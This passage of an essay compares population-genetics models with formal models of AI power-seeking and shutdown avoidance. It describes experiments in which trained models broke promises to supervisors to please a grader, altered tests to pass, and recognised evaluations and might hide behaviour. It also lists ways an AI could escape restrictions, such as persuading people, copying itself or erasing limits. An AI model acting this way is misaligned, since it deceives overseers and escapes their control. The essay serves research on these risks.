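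The mechanism of inheritance can evolve, but so slowly that geneticists can usually ignore the change. Flies caught in Malaysia in the 2010s still passed on most of their genes by the rule that Mendel had found in peas 150 years earlier, and research on the peas had not changed that rule.

### The agents in formal models of AI

Nobody has found a comparably simple rule for how training shapes an AI system's goals. Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine what it does) until it is good at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and further adjustments to the weights make high-scoring attempts more likely. Formal models of power-seeking mostly replace this process with an idealised agent.

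Gallow and Tarsney, for example, assume an agent that maximises expected value. A language model fits this assumption only loosely, because its apparent aims can change with the prompt. In the experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI*, larger models made less consistent errors, which also seems unlike the behaviour of an agent with one fixed set of values. The off-switch game also assumes a robot that maximises expected value, and it requires the robot to have sensible beliefs about what people want.

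The 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues assumes a policy that collects as much reward as possible, which training a large network doesn't guarantee. Turner's deeper objection now is that the paper treats reward as the thing a trained agent tries to get. During training, reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. A robot rewarded for tidying might learn to recognise rubbish and put it in the bin without ever aiming at the reward. Its goals can then differ from its reward function, so counting reward functions is a poor way to find out which goals trained agents are likely to have.

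Turner's mistake, like Jenkin's, was in the assumptions, and the theorem still follows from them. Mendel's experiments supplied a replacement for Jenkin's assumption of blending inheritance, but Turner had no equally precise account of what trained agents actually pursue. Researchers have tried to repair the theorem in two main ways.

### Changing the target

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They considered any procedure whose decisions depend on adjustable settings. Such a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it chooses from the first set, a fixed rearrangement of its settings makes it choose from the second.

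Suppose Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If an agent that picks the highest-valued outcome would die, swapping the values of death and the cherry saves it, just as swapping rewards did at the junction. The same swap works on an agent that always picks the lowest-valued outcome. Each agent survives under four of the six ways of assigning three different values to the outcomes. An agent that runs into the ghost whatever its settings are isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

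For a trained agent, the setting is the reward function and the procedure is the entire training process. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. DQN, an early algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere would not have changed what it did. A better algorithm might stay in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword farther away. If the two rewards were swapped, it would leave to get the sword.

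Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful method can train agents for many tasks. They also expect more power-seeking, since many more outcomes are open to an agent that keeps running. Retargetability is a better assumption for language models than optimality, because companies use much the same methods to train models to write code, answer medical questions or refuse dangerous requests. But the theorem counts the settings that developers could choose, which is little evidence of the ones they will choose. To conclude that an AI would seek power in the real world, Turner and Tadepalli also suppose that different rewards would give it different internal goals, an assumption they call speculative.

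### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to include the effect of training. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function. This function may differ from the one the developers used, but the agent's behaviour in training must be optimal for that goal. They call the set of all goals that meet this condition the training-compatible goal set.

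One example is *CoinRun*, a game in which the developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit everything the agent did. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't return to any state it saw in training. The values of the new states had no effect on its training, so rearranging them gives another training-compatible goal. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly.

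Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent can stay in a workshop forever. Staying there is then worth 10 times the workshop's reward, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent shuts down only if the reward for shutdown is at least 10 times the workshop's, and swapping the two rewards makes it stay. If there are nine places like the workshop, swapping shutdown's reward with each of theirs in turn converts any goal that favours shutdown into nine different goals that favour carrying on. At least 90 percent of the goals formed by rearranging rewards in this way therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With n such places, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

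Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge other simplifications. One is that no reward is negative. This matters because if every state, including shutdown, had a reward of −1, the agent would get a total of −10 by staying in the workshop and only −1 by shutting down, so it would shut down. Another is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set.

Choosing at random among the reward functions that fit the training doesn't explain *CoinRun* well. Most of them give arbitrary values to levels the agent has never seen, so they don't imply that it will run to the end. The real agent did so because the new levels resembled the old ones. Turner made a similar objection using a network trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network tended to go to that corner and look for cheese there, whereas a random compatible goal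 could have sent it anywhere. Krakovna replied that the model is meant to predict only a tendency to avoid shutdown, not everything a trained agent will do. That is a reasonable use for a model, but if resemblance to the training determines where the network goes in a maze, it may well determine how an agent responds to shutdown too.

Krakovna also said that the result was about ordinary reinforcement learning, not language models. A language model is trained on text about many situations before reinforcement learning begins, so few situations are as unfamiliar to it as the theorem requires. Developers also often penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour, and the theorem doesn't include such a penalty.

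### What has lasted

Machine learning has changed less than this may suggest. Ronald Williams published a basic method for turning rewards into changes of weights in 1992, and PPO, a 2017 method that companies later used to train language models, is a fairly small variation on it. Researchers still train almost every large network by gradient descent, which means repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. So a modeller can rely on how training changes the weights. But the argument about catastrophe depends on the goals that result, and nobody can work those out from the training procedure the way a geneticist can calculate the next generation from p and q.

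Some results avoid the problem because they assume nothing about training. Gallow's and Tarsney's proofs apply to any agent that maximises expected value, whether it comes from gradient descent or a method nobody has invented yet. But to apply the proofs to AI built with a given method, someone has to show that the method produces such an agent.

More capable systems may come closer to these idealised agents. The online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes how simple training could produce a system that does maximise reward. Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers, only one of which works, and the working lever gives a reward half the time. The odds that the levers have just been switched are 1 to 30. If they have been switched, the agent's lever always fails, and if they haven't, it fails half the time, so each failure doubles the odds. After five failures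 in a row, the odds are 32 to 30, and it is worth trying the other lever. Training might produce a network that gives up on a lever after five failures, or one that works out the odds and picks the lever more likely to give a reward, even though nothing in the training procedure represents levers or odds.

Pretraining has also weakened one of Turner's arguments. In 2022 Turner thought agents were unlikely to want reward above all, because early in training they wouldn't know what reward was. This made sense for a network trained from scratch. A pretrained language model has already learned about reward from text, so further training can strengthen any tendency to pursue it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, though still not the usual result of training. Both the theorem and part of the case against it had relied on assumptions about training that didn't hold for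 language models.

### Evidence of reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They worked at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They studied checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a run that improved o3's abilities and included no safety training.

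When a grader rewards what the developers want, ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that tries to please the grader from one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

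| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They found a similar change in matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the models on average increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, leadership and even invented EU laws. The results changed much less when the documents set two of these other sources against each other, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. These results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and safety training might have changed them.

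Other models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing its influence lowered the model's reward in training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by altering the tests. On one question of style, this training raised the average difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents were about OpenAI, which may partly explain the weaker result in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Even so, nobody yet has a number for AI training that carries over from one model to another as well as Mendel's one half carries over from peas to flies.

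These results make the 2021 theorem's picture of training somewhat more realistic, but they don't show that the models pursue reward above everything else or want it for its own sake. If training did reliably produce agents that wanted high scores, counting every possible goal would no longer make sense. We would know roughly what the agents wanted, and would have to work out whether shutdown would stop them from getting it.

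The evidence for Krakovna and Kramar's model is mixed. Wanting a high score is compatible with training, so it belongs in their set of goals. But a goal drawn at random from that enormous set is unlikely to be this one, whereas the o3 checkpoints moved towards it as training went on.

Retargetability fits the evidence better. The late checkpoint was much easier to redirect than the early one, as Turner and Tadepalli would expect, although the experiment changed what the model had learned about its grader, not the reward itself. The late checkpoint was also easy to redirect towards honesty, keeping its promise 91 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty. Some habits were harder to change. Højmark and colleagues trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to please users, but on three of four tests it still leaned slightly towards the grader on average, partly because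 the original model already did.

### When research changes the mechanism

Even if we knew that an AI tended to seek reward, we couldn't predict from that alone how it would respond to shutdown. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that several motives could do equally well in training. One AI might want a high score on its current episode, which is the work covered by a single reward. Another might want its developers to deploy it and keep using it. The two could behave identically in training, but the first would have no reason to mind being switched off after the episode, while the second would give up reward to stay in use.

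The length of an episode matters for the same reason the discount rate does in the 2021 theorem. An AI that expects its reward after one short coding problem has little time to take control. If an AI regards months of work as a single episode, taking control might be a good way to raise its score. A company could therefore change whether an AI has a reason to take control by changing how it gives out rewards, without changing the training algorithm.

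Companies will probably also respond to what researchers find. If a company learns that a model seeks reward, it can train the model to stop. According to Redwood Research, this training might instead produce a model that hides the tendency, or one that aims to stay in use. Published research can affect later models more directly, because it may be in their pretraining data. Turner suspects that descriptions of clever AIs chasing reward could make models more likely to behave that way.

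Models can also recognise an experiment. When Højmark and colleagues put a conflict between the grader and the user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. They used invented documents to plant the belief partly to avoid this problem. But they aren't sure the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice the planted belief and hide what it would otherwise have done.

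## What a model has to keep track of

Even if training worked the same way for a century, a theorist modelling it would have to decide which quantities, called state variables, to follow over time. A set of state variables is dynamically sufficient if their present values, together with the model's fixed numbers, are enough to calculate their next values. Richard Lewontin discussed this property in his 1974 book. A savings account with a fixed interest rate needs only one state variable, the balance, because this year's balance and the interest rate are enough to calculate next year's balance.

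Population geneticists usually follow allele frequencies. These are often sufficient, but it takes only two genes to produce a case in which they aren't.

### Two populations with the same allele frequencies

Imagine a microorganism that carries one copy of each gene. One gene has the alleles A and a, and another has the alleles B and b. In two populations, A and B each have a frequency of 0.5. In the first population, A and B always occur together. In the second, having A makes an organism no more or less likely to have B.

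| Alleles carried | Fitness | Share of first population | Share of second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.1 | 50% | 25% |
| A and b | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| a and B | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| a and b | 1 | 50% | 25% |

In the first population the average fitness is 1.05, so the frequency of A in the next generation is 0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05, or 0.524. In the second, only half the organisms with A also have B, so the average fitness is 1.025 and the frequency of A in the next generation is (0.25 × 1.1 + 0.25) / 1.025, or 0.512. A biologist who knew only the allele frequencies would have to make the same forecast for both populations, so at least one forecast would be wrong.

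The gap widens with time. If the first population reproduces by copying, A and B stay together, and A reaches 72 percent after ten generations. If the second thoroughly reshuffles its genes every generation, A reaches only about 63 percent.

The missing quantity is linkage disequilibrium, D, which is the share of organisms with both A and B minus the share there would be if the two were unrelated. D is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the first population and 0 in the second. For two genes with two alleles each, the two allele frequencies and D are dynamically sufficient. But a hundred such genes have more than a million trillion trillion possible combinations of alleles, which is too many to track.

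Recombination often makes this unnecessary. If selection doesn't rebuild the association, D shrinks each generation by a fraction equal to the recombination rate. For genes on different chromosomes that rate is one half, so after ten generations only about 0.1 percent of D is left. For two genes so close together that the rate is one in a thousand, 99 percent is left. Neher and Shraiman (2011) explain in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* that the evolution of many genes becomes much simpler when selection is weak and recombination is frequent. In the model from *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition* (2009), whole combinations of genes abruptly begin to compete with one another once recombination falls below a critical rate. Biologists can therefore measure recombination and selection to find out whether they can safely ignore D.

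Even for a single gene, a model may need to track more than allele frequencies. Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman (2008), in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation*, give the example of plants that fertilise themselves. Suppose a quarter of the plants have two copies of A, half have one, and a quarter have none. A plant with one copy produces all three types, so a generation later the shares are 37.5, 25 and 37.5 percent. The frequency of A is still one half, and it stays there while the plants with one copy gradually disappear. If lacking A caused a disease, the share of sick plants would rise from 25 towards 50 percent without any change in the allele frequencies.

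In animals that breed throughout the year, the missing variable may be whether the population is growing. Breeding early is an advantage in a growing population, because early offspring make up a larger share of a smaller total. In a shrinking population it is better to wait. The same genotype can therefore spread or decline without any change in the animals themselves. A model may also need more than allele frequencies when parents with certain genotypes help their offspring. Lloyd and colleagues show that the next frequency of the altruistic allele then depends on how the alleles are paired in the parents, which can't be worked out from its present frequency.

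### The dispute over beanbag genetics

Ernst Mayr, a Harvard zoologist who studied how species form, made the best-known attack on biology's choice of variables. In a 1959 address quoted by the blog The Molecular Ecologist, he asked what Fisher, Wright and Haldane had contributed to evolutionary theory, and complained that population geneticists had treated each gene as an independent unit and evolution as adding beans to a bag and removing them. In a 1963 book he called this way of thinking "beanbag genetics" and wrote that it was in many ways misleading, because a gene's effect depends on the other genes around it.

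Haldane (1964), in *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics*, began by admitting that the mathematics wasn't impressive. He listed the assumptions behind his own equation for selection, including an infinite population, separate generations and random mating. He also agreed that the theory didn't explain how genes interact in the body, but wrote that a theory that explained everything of that kind would be all of biology, not just a branch of it. A geneticist who knows how many seeds each type of wheat produces can work out which type will spread, without knowing how its genes protect it from rust.

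Haldane's main argument was that verbal reasoning about evolution is unreliable. One example was the claim that mutation sets the pace of evolution because it is the slowest process involved. Haldane replied that a mutation can be rare in each animal but still occur often in the species. If a gene mutates once in 100,000 copies, a species of 300,000 animals with two copies each will produce about six such mutations each generation, so the mutation rate doesn't limit how fast selection can act.

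The peppered moth was another example. A dark form had replaced the pale one in England's industrial districts, and in 1924 Haldane calculated from the speed of the change that the dark moths had a fitness advantage of about 50 percent. Biologists were used to thinking of advantages of 1 percent or less, so few believed him. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell studied the moths in a smoke-blackened wood and found that the dark ones were probably at least twice as fit.

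The moths also show why it matters how alleles are paired. The dark allele is dominant, so one copy is enough to make a moth dark. With a 50 percent advantage, it rises from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent in one generation. If a moth needed two copies to be dark, only one moth in 10,000 would benefit, and the allele would rise from 1 percent to 1.005 percent. Haldane mentioned a recent book that had called the dark allele recessive at first. If it had been, the change would have taken thousands of years instead of fifty.

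Later judgements of this defence differ. Ewens (2008), in *On Haldane's 'defense of beanbag genetics'*, found it rather weak. He pointed out that few mutations are useful and that chance removes most of those, so Haldane's calculation doesn't show what determines the pace of evolution. He accepted the moth example, but noted that it contradicts another of Haldane's calculations, which implies that a species can't sustain such strong selection. Ewens thought Haldane should have relied on larger results, such as the proof that Darwin's theory needs Mendelian inheritance. He added that theorists had made much progress with models of many genes but were still far from answering Mayr.

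Crow (2009), in *Mayr, mathematics and the study of evolution*, took Haldane's side. He thought that Mayr had attacked the simplifications in textbooks rather than the work of the three founders. Fisher had analysed interactions between genes in detail, and Wright had developed a theory of how a population moves from one good combination of genes to another. Crow also noted that Mayr had made a mistake of the kind Haldane warned about. Mayr believed that a few animals founding a new population would sometimes arrive at a new, well-matched set of genes by chance. Nicholas Barton and Brian Charlesworth analysed the idea mathematically in 1984 and found that this was especially unlikely in small founding populations.

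Geneticists have since learned more about how much they lose by ignoring interactions. In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) report that models which add up the effects of genes usually account for more than half of the genetic variation in a trait, and often for nearly all of it. Across 86 human traits, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. Fraternal twins share half as much of their genetic variation as identical twins do, so we would expect this two-to-one ratio if the effects add up.

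Part of the reason is that many alleles are rare. Suppose B makes a plant taller if the plant has C, but shorter if it has c. If C is rare, nearly every plant has c, so B almost always has the same effect. In Hill and colleagues' version of this example, simple addition explains 88 percent of the genetic variation when B and C each have a frequency of 10 percent. It explains 43 percent when both frequencies are 30 percent, and none when they are 50 percent.

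These calculations mostly assume that selection doesn't affect the alleles. Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, argue that most of the variation that survives selection comes from interactions. The dispute isn't over, but geneticists know which facts bear on it, such as how common the alleles are and how strongly selection acts on them.

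### Capability

AI researchers have a complete record of the system they study, which population geneticists lack. A model's weights, together with the training data and the state of the training program, are enough to calculate its next weights. But a large model has many billions of weights, and nobody can read its goals from them. A theorist needs a few quantities that summarise the weights, as allele frequencies summarise a population. Capability, goals and power are candidates drawn from the verbal argument for catastrophe.

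Capability is the easiest to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50 percent time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR now publishes for leading models. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. They then fit a curve to the model's chance of success, which tends to fall as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

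AI models have improved faster than the tasks used to measure them. In spring 2026, the newsletter *Understanding AI* reported that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, growing about tenfold a year.

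Researchers know this rate of growth better than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler varied METR's assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but an error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then really be 17 or 92 hours.

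Equal steps on the scale may not be equal improvements, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. Such measures can still show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

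One number also can't summarise skills that grow at different speeds. METR's new tests included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A theorist would probably need at least two capability variables, one for work that a computer can check and one for work that it can't.

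The present horizon helps to predict the next one as long as the trend continues, but the trend comes from the spending, chips and research that go into new models. If two companies each had a model with a 40-hour horizon, but one had ten times the computing power of the other, their next models would probably differ a great deal. As with the two populations, the prediction needs another variable, which here is computing power.

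Capability may also affect its own growth, since models now help with AI research. Newsroom America mentions a METR study, published with many redactions, which suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 months. If every doubling takes that long, ten doublings take three years. If each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, ten take just under two years, and in theory an unlimited number of doublings would fit into three years. Yet after the first three doublings the two forecasts differ by only about a month, which would be hard to detect with such noisy measurements.

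### Goals and power

Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure goals. In the power-seeking theorems, a goal is a reward function or a value for each final outcome. Experimenters measure narrower things. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures how consistent a model's errors are, which is evidence about whether it pursues any fixed goal. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly a model follows its grader's preferences when they conflict with someone else's, and found a large increase over o3's training.

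Nobody could have calculated the later o3 scores from the earlier ones. Two models with the same score can also behave differently later. Suppose two models each side with the grader in 40 percent of tests, one because its goal is a high score and the other because it has picked up habits that graders happen to reward. If the developers announce that the grader will now reward something else, the first model may change its behaviour immediately, while the second would have to be retrained. When two populations looked the same but would evolve differently, geneticists knew they had to add D, but nobody has identified what to add for AI goals.

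Turner and colleagues define power exactly, as the average success an optimal agent could have across many reward functions. A theorist can calculate it for a junction with four exits, but for an AI system with internet access, nobody can list the states, let alone work out what every action leads to. Tarsney also proved that no single ranking of positions by power will reliably predict what an agent with unknown values chooses.

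Developers could instead count some of the things that give an agent power, such as its money, computing time, passwords and running copies. These are useful to monitor, but their current amounts don't determine their later ones. Two agents might both have the password to a company's bank account. An hour later, one may have emptied the account while the other has paid the invoices it was asked to pay. The result depends on each agent's goals and capability, and on how quickly people notice. A model therefore has to include power, goals and capability together, along with the people who respond to the agent. Nobody has shown that even these variables would be enough.

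### What a model of extinction would need

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson asked what a model must contain before it can test an argument for extinction, rather than proposing variables themselves. In their rocket example, a model must include the Moon's diameter as well as its motion to test whether the rocket will miss, because a rocket can still hit a large Moon that has moved only a little. The modeller must also make some attempt at accuracy, and can't simply invent a speed for the Moon.

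Kovarik and colleagues apply this to an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The extreme form is the hypothesis that almost any goal humans could specify would cause human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether this is true, or on whether any real system could pursue a goal that far. They break one argument for the hypothesis into four steps and derive a condition from each.

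| Step in the argument | What a model must therefore include | An environment that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas like "happiness" are hard to define in physical terms | Human concerns that aren't basic building blocks of the model | A simulated world whose people care only about one known number |
| An agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource | Surroundings that the agent can change or take apart almost completely | Gather Town, a site for virtual conferences, where most objects are inert |
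| Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and environment | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant region of space with no people in it |
| Restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful agent | At least one way around the restrictions | A model of the Earth built in the computer game Minecraft |

They illustrate the last step with a robot that has orders to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone outside to carry out its instructions, build a second robot from its own parts, rub out the chalk, or use a trick its designers never thought of. It is enough for a model to allow one of these routes. Some are easy to add, for instance by giving the agent the option to copy itself, or by hiding part of the environment from the agent's designer.

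Two further conditions apply whatever the argument is. The model should be an attempt to represent its subject accurately. Chess, for example, is a poor model of a medieval war. The model should also be solvable, which is the only condition the real world doesn't meet. This means that excellent experts could find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal, as they can for some versions of poker and many simple decision problems.

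Kovarik and colleagues fear that no model can meet all the conditions, because each condition makes a model more complicated and complicated models are hard to solve. Among the power-seeking models, the four-exit junction is easy to solve, but it contains no people who could go extinct and nothing to take apart. The off-switch game is also solvable, but it represents what is good for the human as a single number, which the human knows. Using experiments instead of proofs might require building the systems that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that extinction from AI is "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

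They infer, but don't prove, that the conditions are incompatible. Their evidence is how demanding the conditions look and the examples they could think of. They add that an unsolvable model could still be useful for experiments, and that theorists could split the question into independent parts and study each in a manageable model.

### Which omissions are harmless

Biologists would have achieved very little if their models had needed to include everything relevant to evolution. Taylor's model of altruism leaves out food, predators, disease and the animals' bodies. Kovarik and colleagues would allow these omissions, because none of them is part of the argument about altruism. But biologists also split their arguments into parts, so no single model had to cover the whole path from genes to new species. Hardy and Weinberg studied inheritance without selection, and Taylor took the rules of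 inheritance for granted when he studied competition between relatives.

The argument about AI can be split in a similar way. Kovarik and colleagues cite work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on what happens when an AI's goal leaves out some of the things people care about. Suppose an AI has 100 fields to divide between crops and forest. People want both, but the AI's goal includes only the harvest, so it cuts down the whole forest. This model leaves out whether people could stop the AI, which is a separate question. It also treats "harvest" and "forest" as basic building blocks, which is acceptable here because the model starts from the designers' mistake and tests only what follows from it.

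Splitting an argument carries the same danger as following A and B separately. Suppose 10 percent of future AI systems have goals that lead them to seek power, and 10 percent can get around the restrictions on them. Then 1 percent of systems have both traits if the traits are unrelated, and 10 percent do if they always occur together. Separate models of goals and restrictions could both be correct and still leave the share of systems with both traits uncertain by a factor of ten. Carlsmith allowed for this by making the probability of each premise conditional on the earlier ones, but two separate models don't supply those conditional probabilities.

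In sexually reproducing populations, recombination keeps breaking up associations between genes, so biologists can often follow each gene separately. Nothing similar separates an AI system's goals from its abilities, since the same training produces both. Training that strongly rewards high scores might give a system the goal of getting them and also the ability to evade the checks on how it gets them. So it looks unsafe to assume that goals and abilities are independent, as biologists often safely can for genes on different chromosomes.

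This is probably a more serious gap than the complexity that worries Kovarik and colleagues. A theorist can always write a simpler model, but needs a way to tell whether the simplification changes the answer. Sometimes mathematics can show this. Thorstad found that dividing a harmless region into 97 rooms instead of one reverses the prediction about shutdown, so theorists now know that they can't ignore how a model divides up the world. Other cases require data. Ewens suggested that the most important question raised by models with many genes was how much linkage disequilibrium exists in natural populations, which algebra could not answer.

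AI developers could start collecting the corresponding data now by testing many versions of a model for both power-seeking and the ability to evade restrictions, and recording how often the two occur together. The result might not hold for much more capable systems, so a theorist would still have to repeat the calculation for several degrees of overlap and report how much the conclusion changes.

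## Decades of correction by other researchers

Biologists learned which simplifications were safe largely by correcting each other's models. These corrections can take a long time even when the mathematics is simple. One of the longest concerns the peacock's tail.

### Zahavi's handicap

Peahens prefer males with impressive tails. Every male would benefit from looking healthy, whether or not he is, so it isn't obvious why a female should trust the display. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that she can trust it because a long tail makes survival harder, so a male who has grown one and is still alive has passed a test. Zahavi called the tail a handicap. He later extended this "handicap principle" to all communication between living things, including human language and signals between cells.

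Suppose half of all males are strong and half weak. With a short tail, 90 percent of strong males and 60 percent of weak males survive to breed. With a long tail, 80 percent of strong males survive but only 20 percent of weak males. Among the survivors, 60 percent of short-tailed males are strong, compared with 80 percent of long-tailed males. A female who picks a long tail is therefore more likely to get a strong mate, as Zahavi argued.

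John Maynard Smith pointed out that if a female chooses a long-tailed male, her sons may inherit his tail as well as his strength, and that we can't settle which matters more with words alone. In the example, if offspring take after their father completely, 68 percent of a long-tailed male's sons survive, compared with 78 percent of a short-tailed male's. Of the long-tailed male's daughters, 84 percent survive, because they inherit his strength without growing the tail. But the average for his sons and daughters together is 76 percent, below the 78 percent for the offspring of a short-tailed male.

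*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes three early models that tested the argument. In the first, by Davis and O'Donald in 1976, any advantage to choosy females soon disappeared. Maynard Smith's model of the same year let daughters inherit their father's quality without his ornament, but it still didn't support the argument. Neither did Graham Bell's 1978 model. Richard Dawkins objected that if costs were attractive in themselves, selection should favour "males with only one leg and only one eye".

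Zahavi replied in 1977 with a two-page letter suggesting that males might adjust their displays to their condition, and that the same display might harm a weak male more than a strong one. This was a different idea, but Zahavi did not name it, and most biologists treated it as another version of the handicap principle. By the late 1980s theorists were using the word "handicap" for several mechanisms. One theorist concluded that the handicap mechanism did not work, and another that it worked sometimes.

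### Grafen's model

In 1990 Alan Grafen published a model in which each male knows his own quality and chooses how much to advertise. A female sees only the advertisement and must infer his quality from it. Grafen found a pair of strategies in which better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. The pair is stable, meaning that neither males nor females could do better by changing their strategy. He wrote that Zahavi's major claims were "thus vindicated".

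Biologists largely agreed. Maynard Smith apologised to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society, and Dawkins withdrew his objection in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. The handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals.

Grafen's model works if a little more advertising harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Suppose a male's number of offspring is the amount he puts into his tail multiplied by the amount he keeps for survival. A strong male has 10 units to divide and a weak one has 6. If both put 3 into their tails, the strong male has 3 × 7 = 21 offspring and the weak one has 3 × 3 = 9. If each then puts in one more, both become a third more attractive, but the strong male gives up only a seventh of what he had kept, while the weak male gives up a third. The strong male's offspring rise to 24 and the weak male's fall to 8. The strong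 male does best by putting in 5 and the weak male by putting in 3, so a female can tell them apart by their tails.

No male in this example wastes anything, which is Penn and Számadó's main point. Each male grows the tail that is best for him, and the weak male doesn't copy the strong one because that would cut his score from 9 to 5. Zahavi originally argued that waste makes signals honest, and he even proposed a special kind of selection that favours waste. In Grafen's model, signals are honest because cheating would leave a male worse off, and selection favours efficiency in signals as it does in any other trait. Penn and Számadó conclude that Grafen had confirmed Zahavi's second hypothesis and mistaken it for the first. The economist Michael Spence had published nearly the same model in 1973, with education in place of tails, but Grafen thought the resemblance unimportant.

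Later theorists proved that signals can be honest even when sending them does the sender no harm. Magnus Enquist had already described such a case in 1985, in which animals announce whether they are strong or weak before competing for food. Suppose the food is worth 4 units, weak animals share it equally when they meet, and an honest weak animal gives way to a strong one. If half its rivals are strong, an honest weak animal gets 1 unit on average. A weak animal that claims to be strong takes all the food from weak rivals, but strong rivals attack it and do 10 units of damage, so it averages −3. Weak animals therefore do better by being honest, even though the announcement itself does them no harm. If only one rival in ten is strong, honesty averages 1.8 and bluffing 2.6, so weak animals will start to bluff.

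Grafen concluded that honest signals must be costly. According to Penn and Számadó, this result came from a separate assumption that signals cost the worst males nothing, which excluded stable outcomes where signals are free or even beneficial. The assumption may be realistic, but honesty doesn't depend on it. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) has since modelled the excluded outcomes directly.

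Maynard Smith's original question also went unanswered. Grafen's companion paper on genetics assumed that a male's quality came from his environment, so females gained no good genes for their offspring and suffered no genetic disadvantage from the tail. Penn and Számadó found only one later study of the problem, by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson. In their model, honest signalling was stable only if the males' advertising did not also harm the females.

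### What defenders reply

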